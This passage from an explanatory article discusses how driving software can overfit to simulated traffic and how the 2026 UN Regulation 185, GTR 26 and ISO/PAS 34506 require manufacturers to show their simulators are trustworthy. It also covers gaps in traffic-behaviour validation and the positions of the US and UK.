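A team that tunes its software against a weighted population of simulated drivers can overfit to that population. Liu and colleagues start every lap with different traffic, which prevents a team from memorising particular scenes and, they argue, makes the test harder to game. But every simulated driver still makes mistakes in the same way, by ignoring one neighbour for a time, and software could learn to exploit that. For example, if a simulated driver who has overlooked the tested vehicle always holds a perfectly steady speed, the software may learn to treat that as a warning, whereas real distracted drivers often slow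 down or drift.

A developer can address this by holding back a type of behaviour. Holding back scenes doesn't solve it, because the same model drives the cars in all of them. The team can tune the software with attentive, distracted and aggressive drivers, and an independent group can then test it with impaired ones. Fail2Drive does something similar with road scenes by forbidding training on its 17 new classes.

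If the software does poorly with a held-out type of road user, such as impaired drivers, it may have overfitted to the types it met in training, or the held-out type may be harder to deal with. To find out which, the tester can hold back a second model of a type that the team did use. Suppose the team tunes the software with distracted drivers who repeat their last action, and its crashes with them fall from 5 to 1 per million. The tester then uses distracted drivers who see the road with a delay, adjusted so that the original software also had 5 crashes per million with them. If the tuned software still has 5, it has overfitted to the first model. If it has 1 or 2, it has probably learned something about handling distracted drivers that doesn't depend on how they are modelled.

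GIGAFLOW's random preferences, BehaviorBench's driving styles and HDSim's distorted drivers could all serve as held-out populations for software tuned in the Michigan environment, and the Michigan drivers could do the same for software tuned on any of those. Each held-out set works properly only once, because after a team has seen the results and fixed the failures, those drivers have become part of its tuning. The next version needs to be tested with new ones.

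## The 2026 UN regulation and ISO specification on trustworthy simulation

Developers can hold back some behaviour types for a final test, but only the law can force them to do so. The most important new rules are two texts that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part. Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its simulator is trustworthy before using the results as evidence of safety. In November, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for doing this.

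### Two texts under two treaties

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) set matching technical requirements for automated driving systems (ADS). They differ in legal force because they belong to different treaties.

| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Status in early December 2026 | draft, open to objections | established on 24 June 2026 |
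| Effect | countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | each country decides how to bring it into national law |

According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's members object within six months. It will not bind countries that have objected or have said they do not intend to apply it yet.

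GTR 26 passed with twelve members in favor, including China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstaining, according to the session record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own rules. A member that finds it can't do so gives its reasons in writing.

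### A competent and careful driver

The central standard requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The texts don't quantify this. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), described the draft's performance requirements as qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and another is that the system must try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Uber's software in Tempe would presumably have failed the second requirement, because it would not brake hard unless braking could prevent the collision.

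The word "cause" could create the same problem as a benchmark's at-fault rule. If the tested vehicle brakes sharply for no reason and a driver on the phone runs into it, the manufacturer can argue that the other driver caused the crash. The broader standard should cover this case, since a careful driver doesn't brake that way.

The forum is due to vote in March 2027 on a guidance document that will explain how to apply the rules, without adding obligations. In July 2026, the drafting group discussed a proposal that manufacturers should explain how they define a competent and careful driver, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers could compare their software with a model of such a driver, as Waymo does with its Reference Driver, or judge the software's behaviour directly, and the proposal does not rank one approach above the other. This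 gives them considerable freedom, because two plausible models of a careful driver can crash at very different rates in the same scene.

### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

Manufacturers must test their software in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafters relied more on the safety case, monitoring after launch and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

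In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London went through the draft's requirements for simulators. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so has an interest in strict rules. The table lists the draft's requirements with made-up examples.

| The manufacturer must | Example |
|---|---|
| state what each simulator covers and its limitations | it covers dry roads but not snow |
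| state its assumptions and sources of uncertainty | simulated drivers react at once |
| estimate numerical errors | a car at 10 m/s moves a metre between updates |
| compare results with real tests and explain differences | the car stops in 20 metres in simulation but 22 on the track |
| match the simulator's quality to the risk | simple images may do for route planning but not for detecting pedestrians at night |
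| keep a record that links simulations to safety claims | an assessor can trace "merges safely" back to particular runs |

A late amendment spelled out the first requirement in the final version of GTR 26. Under paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, manufacturers must document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the full set of programs used to run a simulated test) and identify its limitations, according to UNECE.

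The rules set no minimum level of realism. London thinks this is probably because a simulator's accuracy depends so heavily on how users configure it that simulators are very hard to compare. An industry group is working on standard measures.

According to Sidley, authorities would themselves assess whether the simulator is suitable, and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. They can also run some of these confirmatory tests in simulation. Under a guidance proposal from the European Commission, summarised by UNECE, such tests should stay within the "scope and capability of the toolchain being used".

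It is less clear how thoroughly authorities will check each requirement. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement.

### What the rules say about other road users

Annex 5 of Regulation 185 has a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours, and the requirements cover critical situations as well as normal driving. But the accounts by Sidley and London, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, don't mention a duty to include distracted, drunk or drugged people, or reasonably foreseeable misbehaviour in general, in the test scenarios.

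The drafters' debate about unpredictable road users was largely about animals. An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures asked the drafters to add animals to the definition of "other road user", and some of the others wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* divides road users into those who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules, and those who can't be expected to respond predictably, "such as children and animals". Under the proposal, the safety case would address both groups and allow for the second group's lower predictability.

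Drunk adults and drivers reading messages don't fit this division well, because they know the rules but may not respond predictably. A manufacturer could follow the proposal, simulate children running into the road, and still assume that every adult is sober and attentive.

An authority could still object under the general standard. A competent and careful driver expects to meet drunk people outside bars at closing time, so the safety case for a robotaxi that operates there should explain how the vehicle deals with them. But the authority would have to make that argument itself, and the manufacturer could reply that its scenarios were sufficient. An explicit list of behaviour types would be easier to enforce.

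The three accounts don't mention a separate duty to validate the traffic model either. The traffic model is part of the toolchain, so the general demands about assumptions, limitations and comparisons with reality should apply to it, but a supplier may concentrate on other parts. London says that rFpro validates the sensors, the environment (such as weather and light) and the scene, which includes vehicles and pedestrians as objects that reflect light. This is good evidence that a simulated pedestrian looks right to a camera, but it doesn't test whether she steps into the road when a real pedestrian would.

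The operational design domain, the manufacturer's description of where and when its system may drive, covers roads, speeds, weather, light and the kinds of road users present, but not how those road users behave. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed correcting a passage of the guidance because the domain "does not include a definition of traffic behaviour". Two cities could therefore have the same description even if drivers in one leave half as much space when merging.

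### ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the first international scheme for qualifying the simulators used to test automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the work.

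The specification qualifies a simulator at three levels:

- **Performance:** this level concerns how well the simulator itself works, for example whether a simulated car brakes like the real one.
- **Development:** this concerns how the simulator was built. A company that changes its tyre model without repeating the old checks should have trouble here.
- **Use:** even an accurate simulator can mislead if engineers use it for the wrong purpose, such as using a motorway simulator to support claims about school streets.

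Separating performance from use is valuable because a simulator isn't trustworthy in general, only for particular purposes.

The specification can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the specification, welcomed it but hoped it would develop to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods". Simulators that generate their scenes, like Waymo's, would be an obvious addition.

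### A developer who tests only with IDM traffic

Suppose a developer's robotaxi merges by pulling into small gaps. In a million simulated merges, the IDM driver behind always brakes in time. The developer has also compared the simulator with test-track runs, and the real car's braking and camera images closely match the simulated ones.

| Check | Would it expose the problem? |
|---|---|
| Statement of assumptions and limitations | yes, if the developer admits that every simulated driver is attentive |
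| Estimate of numerical error | no, because a computer can solve the IDM formula accurately and still simulate the wrong kind of driver |
| Comparison with real tests | only if it includes how drivers behind react |
| Confirmatory test in the same simulator | no |
| Confirmatory test on a track | only if the driver behind reacts late |
| ISO qualification: performance | only if it covers the traffic model as well as the car and sensors |
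| ISO qualification: development | probably not, since a team can build an unsuitable traffic model very carefully |
| ISO qualification: use | yes, if the assessor asks whether IDM traffic can support a claim about merging |
| Monitoring after launch | yes, but only once the car is meeting real drivers |

The statement of limitations is the simplest safeguard. If the developer writes "all simulated drivers are attentive and react without delay", the assessor can see that the million merges provide no evidence about distracted drivers and ask for some. But a developer who has never thought about distraction may not list it as a limitation. The developer could truthfully write "the simulator uses a validated car-following model", because researchers validated IDM against traffic jams, but the assessor could not learn from this that the simulated drivers are never distracted.

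Comparison with real driving is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the developer noticing the assumption. Suppose the developer records 1,000 real merges and finds that most drivers take about a second to start braking, while IDM drivers start at once. Under the rules, the developer would have to explain that difference, but it wouldn't find the difference if it compared only its own car's movements.

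The road tests might not reveal the problem either. If one driver in a hundred is looking away long enough to hit the merging car, the chance of meeting none of them in 100 merges is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. A safety driver who takes over before a close merge would make the problem harder to detect.

Confirmatory tests in the same simulator should stay within the toolchain's scope, a rule meant to keep them credible. A distracted driver is outside the scope of IDM traffic, so the assessor would need a track test or a second simulator with different traffic to test how the system responds to one.

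If the developer then adds a distracted driver and tunes the software on it, the software may overfit to that one model of distraction. Neither Sidley nor London describes a rule requiring approval tests to use a different traffic model from the one used in tuning, though an authority could request such a test.

### Supporters and critics

OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, praised the UN rules for combining high safety with flexibility for new technology. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026) also supported the draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive rules. There is a good argument for avoiding a fixed score, because a traffic model can leave out nearly all the drivers who brake late and still score almost as well on the usual measure of realism. A minimum realism score would therefore not have stopped the IDM-only developer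 from leaving them out. A manufacturer may reveal more by having to explain what its simulator can't do than by reporting a score.

The weakness of this approach is that the manufacturer writes the explanation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes five existing ways to assess simulators, including the EU's earlier regulation, for depending on information that companies report about themselves, with few ways to verify it independently, especially when an outside supplier built the model. The UN rules reduce this problem by letting authorities demand audits and extra tests. How much this helps will depend on how often authorities do so and whether their staff know what to ask about traffic models.

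Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues more broadly that the 2022 EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty about automated cars before approval. In his view, it instead moves part of the testing onto public roads and continues it after launch, which makes the public subjects in an experiment. The objection also applies to the UN rules, because they too rely on monitoring after launch.

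Some of this is unavoidable, because no company can measure its cars' death rate before they start carrying passengers. Monitoring can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. Eriksson's objection is strongest where the developer could have simulated the danger beforehand. For example, developers know that some drivers look at their phones, so they have little excuse for learning from a crash that their software can't cope with such drivers.

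In *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, the European Transport Safety Council complained that most of the tests in the draft EU regulation involved only vehicles, that pedestrians and cyclists got too little attention, and that other road users, such as wheelchair users, were not systematically included. The behaviour table in Regulation 185 at least covers people outside cars.

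The UN rules can still change. A new expert group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must propose amendments by January 2029. The European Commission has already listed testing issues that the first version left out. A small amendment would more reliably catch a developer that simulates traffic only with IDM. It could require manufacturers to specify, in the statement of limitations, which kinds of human error their simulated road users make and how they compared those road users with real people.

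### The United States and Britain

The United States has no single federal system for approving automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that don't explicitly address driverless systems, and the states regulate how the vehicles operate, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Federal law also requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a flexible safety case doesn't meet that requirement. Sidley therefore expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, even though the country voted for it.

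NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least the end of July 2027. Its proposed topics include safety cases and advanced testing methods. For now, the IDM-only developer would face no general federal requirement to justify its traffic model before launching in an American city. NHTSA could still act if the cars proved defective once they were on the road, as in the Cruise recall.

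The UK helped lead the drafting of both UN texts. It belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will apply there from the start unless the government opts out. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard, "careful and competent human drivers". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK and the European Commission have also proposed using Regulation 185's approach as a basis for virtual tests in other vehicle rules. If other countries agree, what a simulator leaves out will matter beyond automated driving.
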